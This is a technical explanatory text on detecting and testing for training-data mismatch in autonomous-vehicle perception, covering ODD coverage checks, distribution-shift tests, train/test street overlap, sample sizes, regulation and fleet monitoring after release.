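A manufacturer can check its data for ageing, reuse and bias before releasing a vehicle. It can compare the records kept about each image with the ODD, compare the old camera rig with the new one, compare old and new images statistically, and test the model on labelled recordings from the new vehicle. Only the test measures how many pedestrians the model misses, but the other three checks need few labels or none, so a team would run them first and use the results to decide what to record and label.

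### Comparing the records with the ODD

Suppose a manufacturer wants to reuse 200,000 images for a small car that it will sell in Britain. An SUV recorded them in German cities in 2018 and 2019, with a front camera 1.6 m above the road. The small car's camera will sit at 1.1 m.

The team first needs metadata, the information stored with each image. For every image, it should include:

- the vehicle and its camera rig, with the calibration that was valid on that day
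- the camera model, the version of its image-processing software and the compression setting
- the date, time and GPS position
- the type of road, the weather and the light

With these records, one database query per ODD condition counts the images that cover it. Here the queries would find no images from Britain, none taken after 2019 and none from a camera at 1.1 m. They might also show that only 3% of the images were taken after dark.

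A condition missing from the training data usually harms detection more than one that is under-represented. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* trained a detector on 40,000 images from BDD100K and tested it only on night images. With no night images in the training set, its mAP was 31.8. Replacing 5,000 daytime images with night images raised it to 41.9, and replacing another 15,000 added only 3.6 points.

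Conditions also combine, and the number of combinations grows quickly. For the traffic sign detector, Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, and under the data requirement the dataset must include samples of every viable one. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in each combination would come to about 74,000 images, but the dataset has only 52,000. Unless many combinations are impossible, the dataset cannot meet the requirement as written, and a team has to decide which combinations matter for safety.

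A formal description of the ODD could make that decision traceable. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, a doctoral proposal by Rabe published in June 2026, describes the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines the movement of the car, the movement of other road users and the surroundings. Logical rules remove implausible scenarios, such as a car crossing a motorway. Software then assigns each image to its scenarios and checks whether every scenario has at least one image, whether it has enough, and whether the overall distribution matches the ODD. In the abstract, Rabe promises much smaller datasets with the same performance, but lists the experiments that would measure this as future work.

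Metadata checks can find gaps only in what someone recorded. For example, an image marked "city, rain" may show an empty street. If a workshop replaced the windscreen and nobody measured the camera's angle again, the stored calibration is wrong, and no metadata query will reveal the error.

### Turning gaps into requirements

The next step is to work out which gaps could cause a hazard. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a group of experts goes through a design with a short list of guide words. Abbaspour and colleagues apply the guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" to datasets. For each property of the dataset, such as pedestrians at night, the group asks what would happen if the dataset had none, too few or incorrect ones.

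The table applies this to the German SUV recordings. The numbers in the last column are illustrative, and a real team would derive them from its safety requirements.

| Guide word | Finding | Likely error | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No e-scooter riders with their own label | Riders reported as pedestrians, speed underestimated | At least 2,000 different riders in the training set, all labelled as riders |
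| No | No traffic on the left | Wrong direction for lanes | At least 30% of training images and all test images from British roads |
| Less | Only 3% of images from after dark | Missed pedestrians at night | At least 20% of training images from after dark |
| Less | Few people more than half hidden | Missed pedestrians between parked cars | At least 1,000 different pedestrians who are 50–70% hidden |
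| Wrong | Camera 0.5 m too high | Distances up to 45% too long | All test images from a camera within 2 cm and 0.2° of its position on the new car |

A requirement is testable if two people who check the same dataset must reach the same verdict. Hawkins's requirement that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the vehicle's own camera is not testable, because it sets no limit. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of requirements with clear limits, such as a minimum of 10,000 images, all labelled. They check the verification procedure with trial cases, including a set of 11,000 images of which only 9,500 have labels, which the procedure must reject.

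Even a testable requirement can fail to cover a hazard. Another of their example requirements allows labelled pedestrians to be at most 70% hidden, and they test it with values of 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. A dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass. To cover the hazard of a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, the requirement also needs a minimum number of partly hidden pedestrians.

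Abbaspour and colleagues note that HAZOP takes a lot of work and depends on the participants' judgement. For example, a group that has never driven in Australia is unlikely to ask about kangaroos. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore recommend combining HAZOP with other methods, such as fault tree analysis, which traces a known hazard back to possible causes in the data.

### Measuring how far apart two camera rigs are

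A manufacturer with several old vehicles also has to choose whose recordings to reuse. Bader and colleagues propose a measure for this, the Rig Contrastive Distance, which needs only the calibration of both rigs. It first assigns a cost to every pair of cameras, one from each rig:

C_ij = λ_t · ‖t_i − t_j‖ + λ_r · d(r_i, r_j) + λ_f · |f_i − f_j|

Here *t* is a camera's position, *r* its orientation and *f* its field of view, while *d* is the angle between two orientations. The weights λ determine how much each difference counts. Software then pairs up the cameras so that the total cost is as small as possible, and leaves any surplus cameras unpaired. With *N_A* and *N_B* cameras in the two rigs, the distance is

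D = α · (mean cost of the pairs) + (1 − α) · |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B)

Suppose the old rig has eight cameras and the new one has six. The count term is then 2/8, or 0.25. The six paired cameras have the same lenses and directions as before but sit 0.5 m lower. Bader and colleagues fitted λ_t = 2.427 and α = 0.679 for the detector BEVDet, so the mean cost is 2.427 × 0.5, or 1.21, and the distance is 0.679 × 1.21 + 0.321 × 0.25, or 0.90. Multiplying the distance by a fitted scale factor of 0.232 predicts a loss of 21% of the mAP. BEVDet lost 30% on CamShift, where the cameras moved by a similar amount, so the prediction is at least of the right order of magnitude.

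If the new lenses also have a 20° narrower field of view, the fitted weight of 0.227 per degree adds 4.5 to the mean cost. The distance rises to 4.0 and the predicted loss to 93%. This prediction agrees with the near-total failures that Bader and colleagues observed with unfamiliar lenses.

They checked the measure on rigs not used for the fitting. The table gives the rank correlation between the distance and the measured loss. A value of 1 means the distance put all pairs of rigs in the right order, and 0 means its ranking had no correlation with the ranking by loss.

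| Detector | Weights fitted to this detector | Weights fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BEVFusion | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| PETR | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Fast-BEV | 0.10 | 0.59 |

For three detectors, the distance helps identify which old vehicle is the best source. The result for Fast-BEV may partly reflect a failed fit. All its λ weights are exactly 1, which suggests the fitting procedure never moved from its starting values. The shared weights worked much better.

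The formula gives the same distance in both directions between the SUV and the small car, although the losses can differ. The count term treats a missing rear camera like a missing second front camera, and removing the term changed the correlations by no more than 0.005. A team must train its detector on several rigs before it can fit the weights. Bader and colleagues tested the measure only in simulation, and they consider it better for ranking rigs than for predicting a particular mAP. The measure does not account for colour, resolution, lens distortion or anything in front of the camera.

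### Comparing old and new images

To find those other differences, a team needs some images from the new vehicle but does not have to label them. A two-sample test then checks whether the features a network extracts from the old and new images could come from the same distribution.

The team can check for mismatch by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure of difference described earlier, between the old and new images. It then mixes all the images together, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating the random split many times. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value as large as the original one, the difference is statistically significant. An alternative is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which examines one feature at a time. It sorts the feature's values and measures the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions. With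 ten features, the significance threshold for each test falls from 5% to 0.5%, because running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), the early reference study, altered small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects in many ways and counted how often different tests detected the shift. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the image classifier's class probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it detected 25% and 66%.

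A team can also train a second network to tell old images from new ones, using half of the images for training and the other half for testing. If the old and new images are alike, the network should do no better than guessing. With 1,000 test images, half of them old, guessing gives more than about 526 correct answers only 5% of the time, so a higher number indicates a real difference. Rabanser and colleagues found this method poor with 100 images or fewer, but it lets engineers look at the images that the network most confidently labels as new and see what has changed. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses a simpler classifier, which assigns each sample to the group of its nearest neighbours, and estimates the size of the difference from that classifier's test accuracy.

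Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing dataset affinity prediction in object detection to assess training data*, built a similar classifier into a vehicle detector. They trained the detector on six sets of images, including some from dashboard, surveillance and drone cameras. For each vehicle it detects, it also outputs which set the vehicle most resembles. They then removed training images from sets that rarely matched the target images, without losing accuracy. A manufacturer could use this method to decide which old recordings are worth keeping. But the detector always assigns one of the known sets, even to a vehicle unlike any of them, and it outputs nothing for a vehicle it misses.

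All these tests assume that images are independent, but frames from the same drive are not. Two sets of ten drives with the same car in the same city will differ in weather and traffic, so a test on thousands of frames will probably find a significant difference between them. The team should therefore keep whole drives together in the random splits. It can also compare old drives with other old drives to see how much difference is normal.

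### Harmless differences and hidden ones

A statistically significant difference may have no effect on accuracy. If the edge of the new car's bonnet appears at the bottom of every image, a network can distinguish old images from new ones almost perfectly, while the pedestrian detector works as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues found something similar with photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a classifier on views from one side and tested it on views from the other. The statistical test clearly detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate.

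*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) confirms this for newer methods outside driving, in a study of models for tabular data such as bank and hospital records. On four datasets, accuracy dropped by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. Yet all five standard detectors of distribution shift separated old from new data well, scoring at least 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A team that stopped a release at every such alarm would waste much of its time.

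The opposite error, missing a change that matters, is more dangerous. Image statistics cannot reveal a changed speed limit and can easily miss a few e-scooters. If an e-scooter appears in one of every 500 new images, a sample of 1,000 contains about two such images, or 0.2%. That is far below the 10% share of altered images that Rabanser and colleagues often failed to detect.

A mismatch can also leave the features almost unchanged. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera tilt of 1° shifts the image by only 17 pixels, yet it can change a distance estimate from 30 m to 46 m. Developers often train networks on randomly shifted images so that small shifts do not affect the output. The features from such a network may hardly change when the camera tilts.

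The day-and-night experiment may be an example. Before any correction, the MMD test gave an average p-value of 0.03, which is significant. Adding daytime images that a generative model had converted to night raised it to 0.15, which is not. But the detector trained on daytime images and such conversions scored only 37.9 at night, compared with 45.5 for the detector trained on a set in which half the images were real night images. The study does not specify which training set it used for the test, so the two results may concern different images. Even so, a p-value of 0.15 means only that the test did not detect a significant difference with 1,000 images per set.

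Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a difference is harmful by labelling the images that most clearly look new and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every image. The method works best if the unusual appearance and the errors have the same cause. If the images stand out because of the bonnet, for example, they are no better than a random sample for finding missed pedestrians.

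Other researchers try to do without new labels. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and react only when the estimate rises. The second model also has to learn from labelled data, so if those data contain no e-scooters, its estimate for e-scooter riders is unreliable too.

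### Testing on the new vehicle's own images

The team therefore still has to test the model on labelled images from the new vehicle, recorded recently and in the places where customers will drive. For the small car, this means driving a prototype through British cities with the camera in its final position. The time-split test described earlier then shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the age of the training data.

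People who did not develop the model should assemble these test data, as in Hawkins's example. The developers there train many candidate models and use their own test images to choose one. The highest score is partly due to luck, so the chosen model must be tested on new images. The independent team also adds difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light, and alters existing images where it has no real ones. It adds artificial haze in steps and finds that the chosen model meets the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Because the haze scale is artificial, someone still has to establish how much real fog corresponds to 0.5.

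### Test streets that the model already knows

A test can give too high a score if the training images come from the same streets as the test images, even when the camera and country are right. Developers of public datasets usually assign whole drives to either training or testing, but cars often cover the same streets many times, so a street can end up in both sets.

Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied geographic overlap between training and test data for models that map lanes, road edges and crossings from camera images. In nuScenes, 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, which covers more streets, the share is 41.9%. When they divided both datasets by area so that training and test streets did not overlap, the mAP of the model MapTRv2 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse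 2.

The models had partly memorised the streets. With the original division of the data, one model drew a side road that no camera could see at that moment. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised the score by up to 24.9 points with the original division, but by at most 0.7 when the training and test streets were separate. A manufacturer that relied on the first result would pay for more frames of streets it had already recorded, although it needed frames of new streets.

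The effect extends to planning. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for models that plan a path from sensor data, lie within 4 m of a training scene. The researchers trained each model once with the original division into training and test scenes and once with a division that took them from separate areas. They then tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises collisions, leaving the road and slow progress.

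| Model | Original division | Separate areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The location of the loss is strong evidence of memorisation. DiffusionDrive gained 6.9 points from the original division where one of that division's training drives had passed in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere, which is within the statistical uncertainty. The averages also understate the danger, because most of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

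In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) gave a model no camera images, only stored information from earlier drives at the same place. It matched or beat leading models on NAVSIM but did much worse on two other benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. This suggests that NAVSIM seldom requires a model to react to current traffic, which is a separate weakness from models memorising streets.

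The two groups disagree about how much ordinary models rely on memory. According to Poh and colleagues, Löwens and colleagues left Pittsburgh out of the training data, found no loss for DrivoR there and concluded that memorised places are an unlikely explanation for good scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They tested only on recorded scenes, whereas the test used by Löwens and colleagues includes artificially rendered ones. Leaving out a whole city also adds a regional difference, so comparing places with and without an earlier drive gives better evidence. That comparison supports Poh and colleagues for recorded scenes, which a manufacturer would normally use.

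For object detection, the size of the effect is less certain. Lilja and colleagues considered the original nuScenes division fair for this task, because the same vehicle does not stand in the same place in both sets. But when Poh and colleagues divided nuScenes by area, SparseDrive's detection mAP fell from 41.8 to 32.8. A detector may learn which walls and signposts on a familiar street are not vehicles. However, the two scores come from different test scenes, so some of the nine-point drop may be due to harder streets.

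Overlap between training and test streets can be acceptable for a driverless taxi that stays within one district, because it will drive on the streets it was trained on, at least until roadworks change them. A car sold throughout Britain will mostly drive on streets that are missing from its training data, so its test streets should be missing from that data too. To ensure this, the team should assign whole areas to either training or testing and use the GPS positions to confirm that they do not overlap. Comparing images for near-duplicates, which Abbaspour and colleagues also mention, finds neighbouring video frames but can miss the same street in different light.

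### How many encounters a test needs

If a model misses a proportion *p* of pedestrians, the probability that it misses none in *n* independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Zero misses in *n* encounters therefore show that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 encounters without a miss. If the model misses someone, the test has to be larger.

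| Misses found | Encounters to show less than 5% | Less than 1% | Less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |

The team has to choose the number of encounters in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result happened to look good. It also has to define a miss in terms of safety. For a car at 50 km/h, an encounter could count as a miss if the model has not reliably detected the pedestrian by the time the car is 23 m away.

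Frames of one video are not independent encounters. A camera that takes 12 images per second produces 300 frames of the same pedestrian in 25 seconds. A standard correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per pedestrian and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 frames of 100 pedestrians and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 24.2, so the frames are equivalent to 124 independent ones and the bound is 2.4% instead of 0.1%. Counting the 100 pedestrians is simpler and safer, and gives a bound of 3%.

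Different pedestrians on the same drive also share the weather, the light and the state of the camera. Poh and colleagues therefore calculated their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole drives at random instead of single scenes. At 1,172 places without an earlier training drive, for example, the version of LTF trained on separate areas seemed to be 2.8 points better, but almost all of this difference came from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

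Encounters need to be counted separately for each group in each condition, because 300 encounters with adults by day don't show how well a system detects children at night. If test cars meet one wheelchair user after dark in every 50 hours of driving, 300 such encounters take 15,000 hours. Staged scenes on a test track can shorten this, but 300 passes by the same actor in the same wheelchair are again not independent.

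A fresh test also loses its value once the team uses it to improve the model. If the model misses four of 300 children, and the developers retrain it until it finds them all, the result does not show a miss rate below 1% for other children. To show that, the developers need to test the model on 300 new children.

A system that passes the test could still miss many pedestrians. At a miss rate of 1%, a fleet that meets a million pedestrians a day would miss 10,000 of them, and showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million encounters without a miss. A test before release can therefore rule out a large mismatch, such as a camera at the wrong height, but it cannot show by itself that the car is safe. That also requires evidence from other sensors, from tracking over time and from monitoring after release.

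### What standards and law require

A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 must take some of these steps. According to Hawkins, they include the safety analyses and traceable requirements of the dataset lifecycle described earlier. Every test of an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion. If the system meets its requirements only in some conditions, the manufacturer must identify those conditions and report them to the team responsible for the whole vehicle.

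The manufacturer largely chooses the methods. HAZOP is one of several possible forms of safety analysis. The requirements Hawkins lists do not include a distance between camera rigs, a two-sample test or a minimum number of encounters. The specification is also voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about where data come from. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. Read literally, these requirements cover regional bias and much data reuse.

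Article 10 does not apply directly to cars, however, because Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the rules for approving motor vehicles, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 instead amend those vehicle rules so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data, into account when it adopts further rules under them for AI safety components. An approval authority that wanted to reject a car sold in Portugal because its perception system was trained only on German images would therefore need a ground in the vehicle approval rules, since the Act itself provides no direct one.

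## Detecting mismatch in vehicles already on the road

A car can pass every test before release and develop a mismatch later. A workshop may refit the front camera at a slightly different angle, or the owner may move abroad. Nobody labels the images that customers' cars record, so the manufacturer can't count the pedestrians the model misses. It has to rely on indirect signals from software in the car and on evidence that arrives hours or months later.

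### Signals that need no labels

A runtime monitor is software that runs alongside the perception model and raises an alarm when the model's output may be wrong. One common type measures how far the features of each new image lie from those of the training images, for example as the average squared distance to the 50 nearest. Engineers set the alarm threshold in advance, for instance at the distance that only 1% of normal images exceed. Such a monitor can react to dense fog or a new lens but, like the tests on stored images, it can miss a camera tilt of 1°.

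An out-of-distribution detector is any monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. One way to build it is to measure feature distance, and another is to use a second network that compresses and reconstructs each image. This network is trained only on the same training data, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, and the detector flags images that differ greatly from their reconstructions. This method can detect a delivery robot on the pavement, but it cannot detect a new speed limit.

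Model uncertainty is a third signal. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and developers can also run several separately trained versions of a model and measure how much their outputs differ. But a pedestrian the model misses has no box and therefore no confidence score. Versions trained on the same recordings may also all miss the same pedestrian, in which case their outputs would not differ.

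A monitor can also compare outputs that should match. If the camera-based model places a parked car 29 m away and the lidar measures 20 m, at least one of them is wrong. Comparing successive frames provides a similar check without lidar. In the earlier example of a lowered camera, every estimated distance was 1.45 times the true distance. When that car drives 5 m towards a lamp post, the estimated distance shrinks by 7.25 m, which doesn't match the 5 m that the wheel sensors measure. Neither check can reveal an object that no sensor detects in any frame.

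*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two of these ideas. Several different perception models run at once, and a voter excludes any model whose object list deviates too far from the others. A separate monitor looks for objects unlike the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simple backup that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The backup isn't trained on data, so gaps in training data don't affect it. Aslam and colleagues tried the voter and the monitor in a real vehicle, but their evaluation is qualitative and gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Voting can also fail when the models share a mismatch. If most of them learned from an SUV's images, they will agree on the wrong distance in a small car, and the voter may exclude the only correct model.

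Online calibration checks the camera's tilt and height. On a straight, flat road, the lane markings appear to converge at a point on the horizon. The 1° tilt in the earlier example moves that point by about 17 pixels. Bumps and braking make any single estimate unreliable, but averaging many estimates removes most of the error. If single estimates scatter by 10 pixels, the average of 400 independent ones is accurate to about half a pixel, or 0.03°. Lowering the camera doesn't move the horizon, so the software has to estimate height from how fast the road surface moves through the image at a known vehicle speed.

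This method is the most direct check for a moved camera, but it cannot detect a new kind of road user. Correcting the stored calibration may not fully restore accuracy, as the CHARM3R results showed.

### How often the monitors are right

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compared several monitors for a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. The test covered a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. A frame counted as a failure if any road user in that corridor had no detection of the right class within 3 m, which happened in 15% of the frames.

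The paper's own monitor, TRIM, summarises the detector's internal activity. It calculates the average, spread, maximum and two percentiles for each of 384 internal channels. A small network then processes these values over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The network was trained on labelled failures but needs no labels in use.

The table compares the monitors. The ranking score is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal frame, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the share of normal frames that set off an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of the failures.

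| Monitor | Ranking score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's highest confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence monitor did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so their highest detection confidence also tends to be higher. Using four frames improved TRIM, but it still flagged three quarters of the normal frames. Even with its threshold set to catch only half of the failures, it flagged 24% of the normal frames.

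These figures cover ordinary misses, not data mismatch, because the training and test scenes come from the same sensor and the same two cities. A monitor trained on one vehicle's failures may itself be subject to data mismatch when used on another vehicle.

Even a much better monitor would mostly raise false alarms if mismatched frames were rare. If a share *π* of frames is mismatched, and the monitor flags a share *r* of those and a share *a* of the normal frames, the probability that an alarm is right is

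P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

Suppose 0.1% of frames are mismatched, and the monitor catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of normal frames. In a million frames, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 mismatched frames and 9,990 of the 999,000 normal ones, so only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. With TRIM's rates and equally rare mismatches, about one alarm in 800 would be correct.

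At 12 images per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every eight seconds. A car that braked each time would endanger the traffic behind it, and one that switched to a simple backup each time would hardly use its main perception model. Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out brief errors, but low sun can cause false alarms for minutes. The car also travels about 7 m during each half second of waiting at 50 km/h. Single-frame alarms are therefore more useful for deciding what to record than when to brake.

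### Pooling evidence over trips and vehicles

A wrongly mounted camera affects nearly every frame it records, and a new region affects nearly every frame from every car there. Even a monitor that is almost useless on single frames can detect such a persistent mismatch if the manufacturer adds up its alarms across many frames.

Suppose a weak monitor flags 1% of frames from normal cars and only 3% from cars with a moved camera. The manufacturer checks one frame per minute, so that the samples are nearly independent, and collects 2,000 frames from each car. It expects about 20 flagged frames from a normal car and 60 from a car with a moved camera. If it inspects every car with at least 40 flagged frames, it will select more than 99% of the cars with a moved camera and about one in 20,000 of the normal ones.

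If one car in 1,000 has a moved camera, a fleet of 100,000 contains 100 such cars. The rule finds nearly all of them and wrongly selects about five others, so about 95% of the cars it selects have a moved camera. Mismatched cars are as rare here as mismatched frames were in the previous example, and the monitor is far weaker, so the better result comes entirely from using more samples.

Real cars vary more than this calculation assumes. A car with no fault in a rainy area might have an alarm rate of 2% and exceed the limit about half the time. The manufacturer should therefore compare each car with others on similar roads in similar weather, and with its own record from before the last repair. Pooling frames doesn't help if the signal doesn't respond to the mismatch. For example, if the monitor flags 1% of frames whether or not the camera is tilted, it can't detect the tilt however many frames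 are pooled.

At one sample per minute, collecting 2,000 samples takes 33 hours of driving, or about a month for someone who drives an hour a day. If a mismatch affects a whole region, 1,000 cars there can collect that many in two minutes, although the manufacturer should spread the sampling over several days so that one rainstorm doesn't skew the result.

For a single car, change-point detection can shorten the wait. This method looks for the moment at which a stream of measurements starts to follow a different distribution. A standard version keeps a running score:

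S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln(g/f))

Here *f* is the probability of the latest observation in a sound car, and *g* is its probability in a mismatched one. With the rates above, each alarm adds ln(3%/1%), or 1.10, to the score, and each frame without an alarm subtracts 0.02. The score stays near zero in a sound car and climbs in a mismatched one. A limit of 13.8 guarantees an average of at least a million samples between false alarms, and a mismatched car reaches it after roughly 1,050 samples, about half as many as before. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but slow detection.

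*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies change-point detection to the errors a car makes in predicting other road users' paths. The car can measure these errors itself a few seconds later, when it observes where the others went. Errors also rise and fall in normal driving, so the method uses separate reference distributions for different conditions. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) finds that a shift is hard to detect in datasets where the normal conditions lie close together and errors scatter widely within each.

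Prediction errors are a poor signal for some perception faults. A pedestrian whom the car never detects has no predicted path, so there is no prediction error to measure. If a lowered camera makes the car overestimate every distance, the prediction and the measured outcome share the same error, which hides part of the problem.

### Evidence that arrives later

In shadow mode, a model runs in the car without controlling it, and software compares the model's output with what happened. If the driver brakes hard and the model's object list shows a clear road, the car saves the last few seconds of data for inspection. This lets the manufacturer test a new perception model in thousands of customers' cars before it controls any of them.

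The driver's behaviour is an imperfect label, because people also brake when they have missed a turning and sometimes overlook a cyclist whom the model detected. Later frames can provide a better label. If the model misses a pedestrian at 60 m but detects the same person at 20 m, software can trace the person back through the recording and mark every frame in which the model missed them. This works only if the model eventually detects the pedestrian.

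Shadow mode also gives weaker evidence about planning than about perception, because the car never carries out the model's plan. In Huang and colleagues' tests on an electric van, a model without side views planned a path less than a metre from the driver's, but the van left its lane when the model steered.

Another source of delayed labels is sampled annotation, in which people label a small share of the fleet's recordings. The sample has to include recordings that no monitor flagged. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of encounters with pedestrians. Annotators find that the model missed the pedestrian in 20% of those encounters and in 0.5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is

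0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.5% = 0.7%

The monitor picks out unusually difficult encounters, but about 70% of the misses were in encounters it didn't flag. A manufacturer that labelled only the flagged encounters would overestimate the miss rate and never look at most of the misses.

Incident reports are the slowest signal. If a mismatch causes one injury crash in every 10 million km, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each cover 15,000 km a year will have about three such crashes a week. Each may look like an isolated case until someone notices, for example, that most of the cars had a new windscreen. The manufacturer can find such a pattern sooner if it records the car's repair history, camera version and software version in every report.

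### Choosing what to record

A fleet captures far more video than anyone can transmit or label, so software in the car has to select which seconds to keep. Reis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of recording trigger. A data-intrinsic trigger evaluates each frame on its own. It may apply a fixed rule, such as recording when braking exceeds a certain force, search for a concept such as "person on an e-scooter", or detect a difference between expected and observed behaviour, as in shadow mode. A dataset-specific trigger compares each frame with those already in the dataset.

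Suppose a manufacturer wants images of 2,000 e-scooter riders, including 500 after dark, and already has images of 1,500, all taken by day. A data-intrinsic trigger for e-scooters will record thousands more daytime riders, while a dataset-specific trigger will assign a low value to a daytime rider and a high value to one after dark.

Many anomaly detectors fall between the two. They learn what is normal from a dataset, but this reference stays fixed until the next software update. It is useful to flag the first delivery robot in a city, but such a detector will flag delivery robots just as readily once they are common.

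Reis and colleagues therefore propose a closed loop. The value of a new frame is

ψ = V(θ̂, θ*, z)

where *θ̂* is an estimate of what the dataset now contains, *θ\** describes what it should contain, and *z* stands for the features of the new frame. The car keeps the frame if it would bring the dataset closer to the target, and then updates the estimate. In the update formula, every frame changes the estimate, whether or not the car keeps it. Taken literally, the car could discard 500 night-time riders and count them as collected. The accompanying text avoids this by requiring the decision to affect the estimate. Cars in a fleet would also have to share one estimate, or each of them would set out to collect the same riders.

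Reis and colleagues leave validating this approach in real driving to future work. A trigger also depends on what the software in the car can recognise. If the perception model classifies every e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, a trigger that searches its output for e-scooters will record nothing, which is another reason to keep a random sample.

### From an alarm to a new release

If the evidence suggests that only one car is affected, recalibrating its camera may be enough. The manufacturer can switch off the affected function until a workshop has recalibrated the camera. A driverless car needs a response that works without anyone inside. In the design by Aslam and colleagues, the car can stop by itself, and a remote operator can change its settings or drive it if the automatic measures are not enough.

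If many cars are affected, the manufacturer should first restrict the ODD, because retraining takes time. If the model now detects pedestrians only up to 30 m, for example, a software update could limit the cars to the speed calculated earlier, about 58 km/h, while the team investigates. The restriction needs testing too, since some Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes even after an update meant to keep them away.

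The team then has to find out whether new data can solve the problem. Huang and colleagues group the possible causes by what can fix them. Local training data can help with unfamiliar streets, but it can't supply a view that the camera doesn't capture or make a slow model faster. In a simulator, the driving model SimLingo collided on 80 to 90% of routes when it had too little time to calculate its output. On the van, the two candidates with the highest benchmark scores were too slow, and neither completed a trip. A manufacturer that uses a larger model to fix a data gap could cause the same problem in older cars with slower computers.

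Where data can help, developers follow a cycle that Abbaspour and colleagues call the data flywheel. The fleet flags a likely error, people correct the labels, and developers retrain and re-release the model. Tesla had fed more than nine billion miles of supervised driving into its version by early 2026. At Waymo, a separate model called the Critic searches more than 100 million driverless miles for examples of poor driving, which the company then uses in simulation. These totals show the scale of the cycles, but not how quickly they detect or correct a particular mismatch.

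Training on new recordings can also make a model worse. In *Data Quality Aware Approaches for Addressing Model Drift of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2024), Mirza, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to mark objects in images. When they replaced about a third of the training images with blurred ones, a measure of overlap between the marked and true areas fell from 0.405 to 0.369. They recommend selecting new images by quality, or by whether their features resemble those of images the old model handled correctly.

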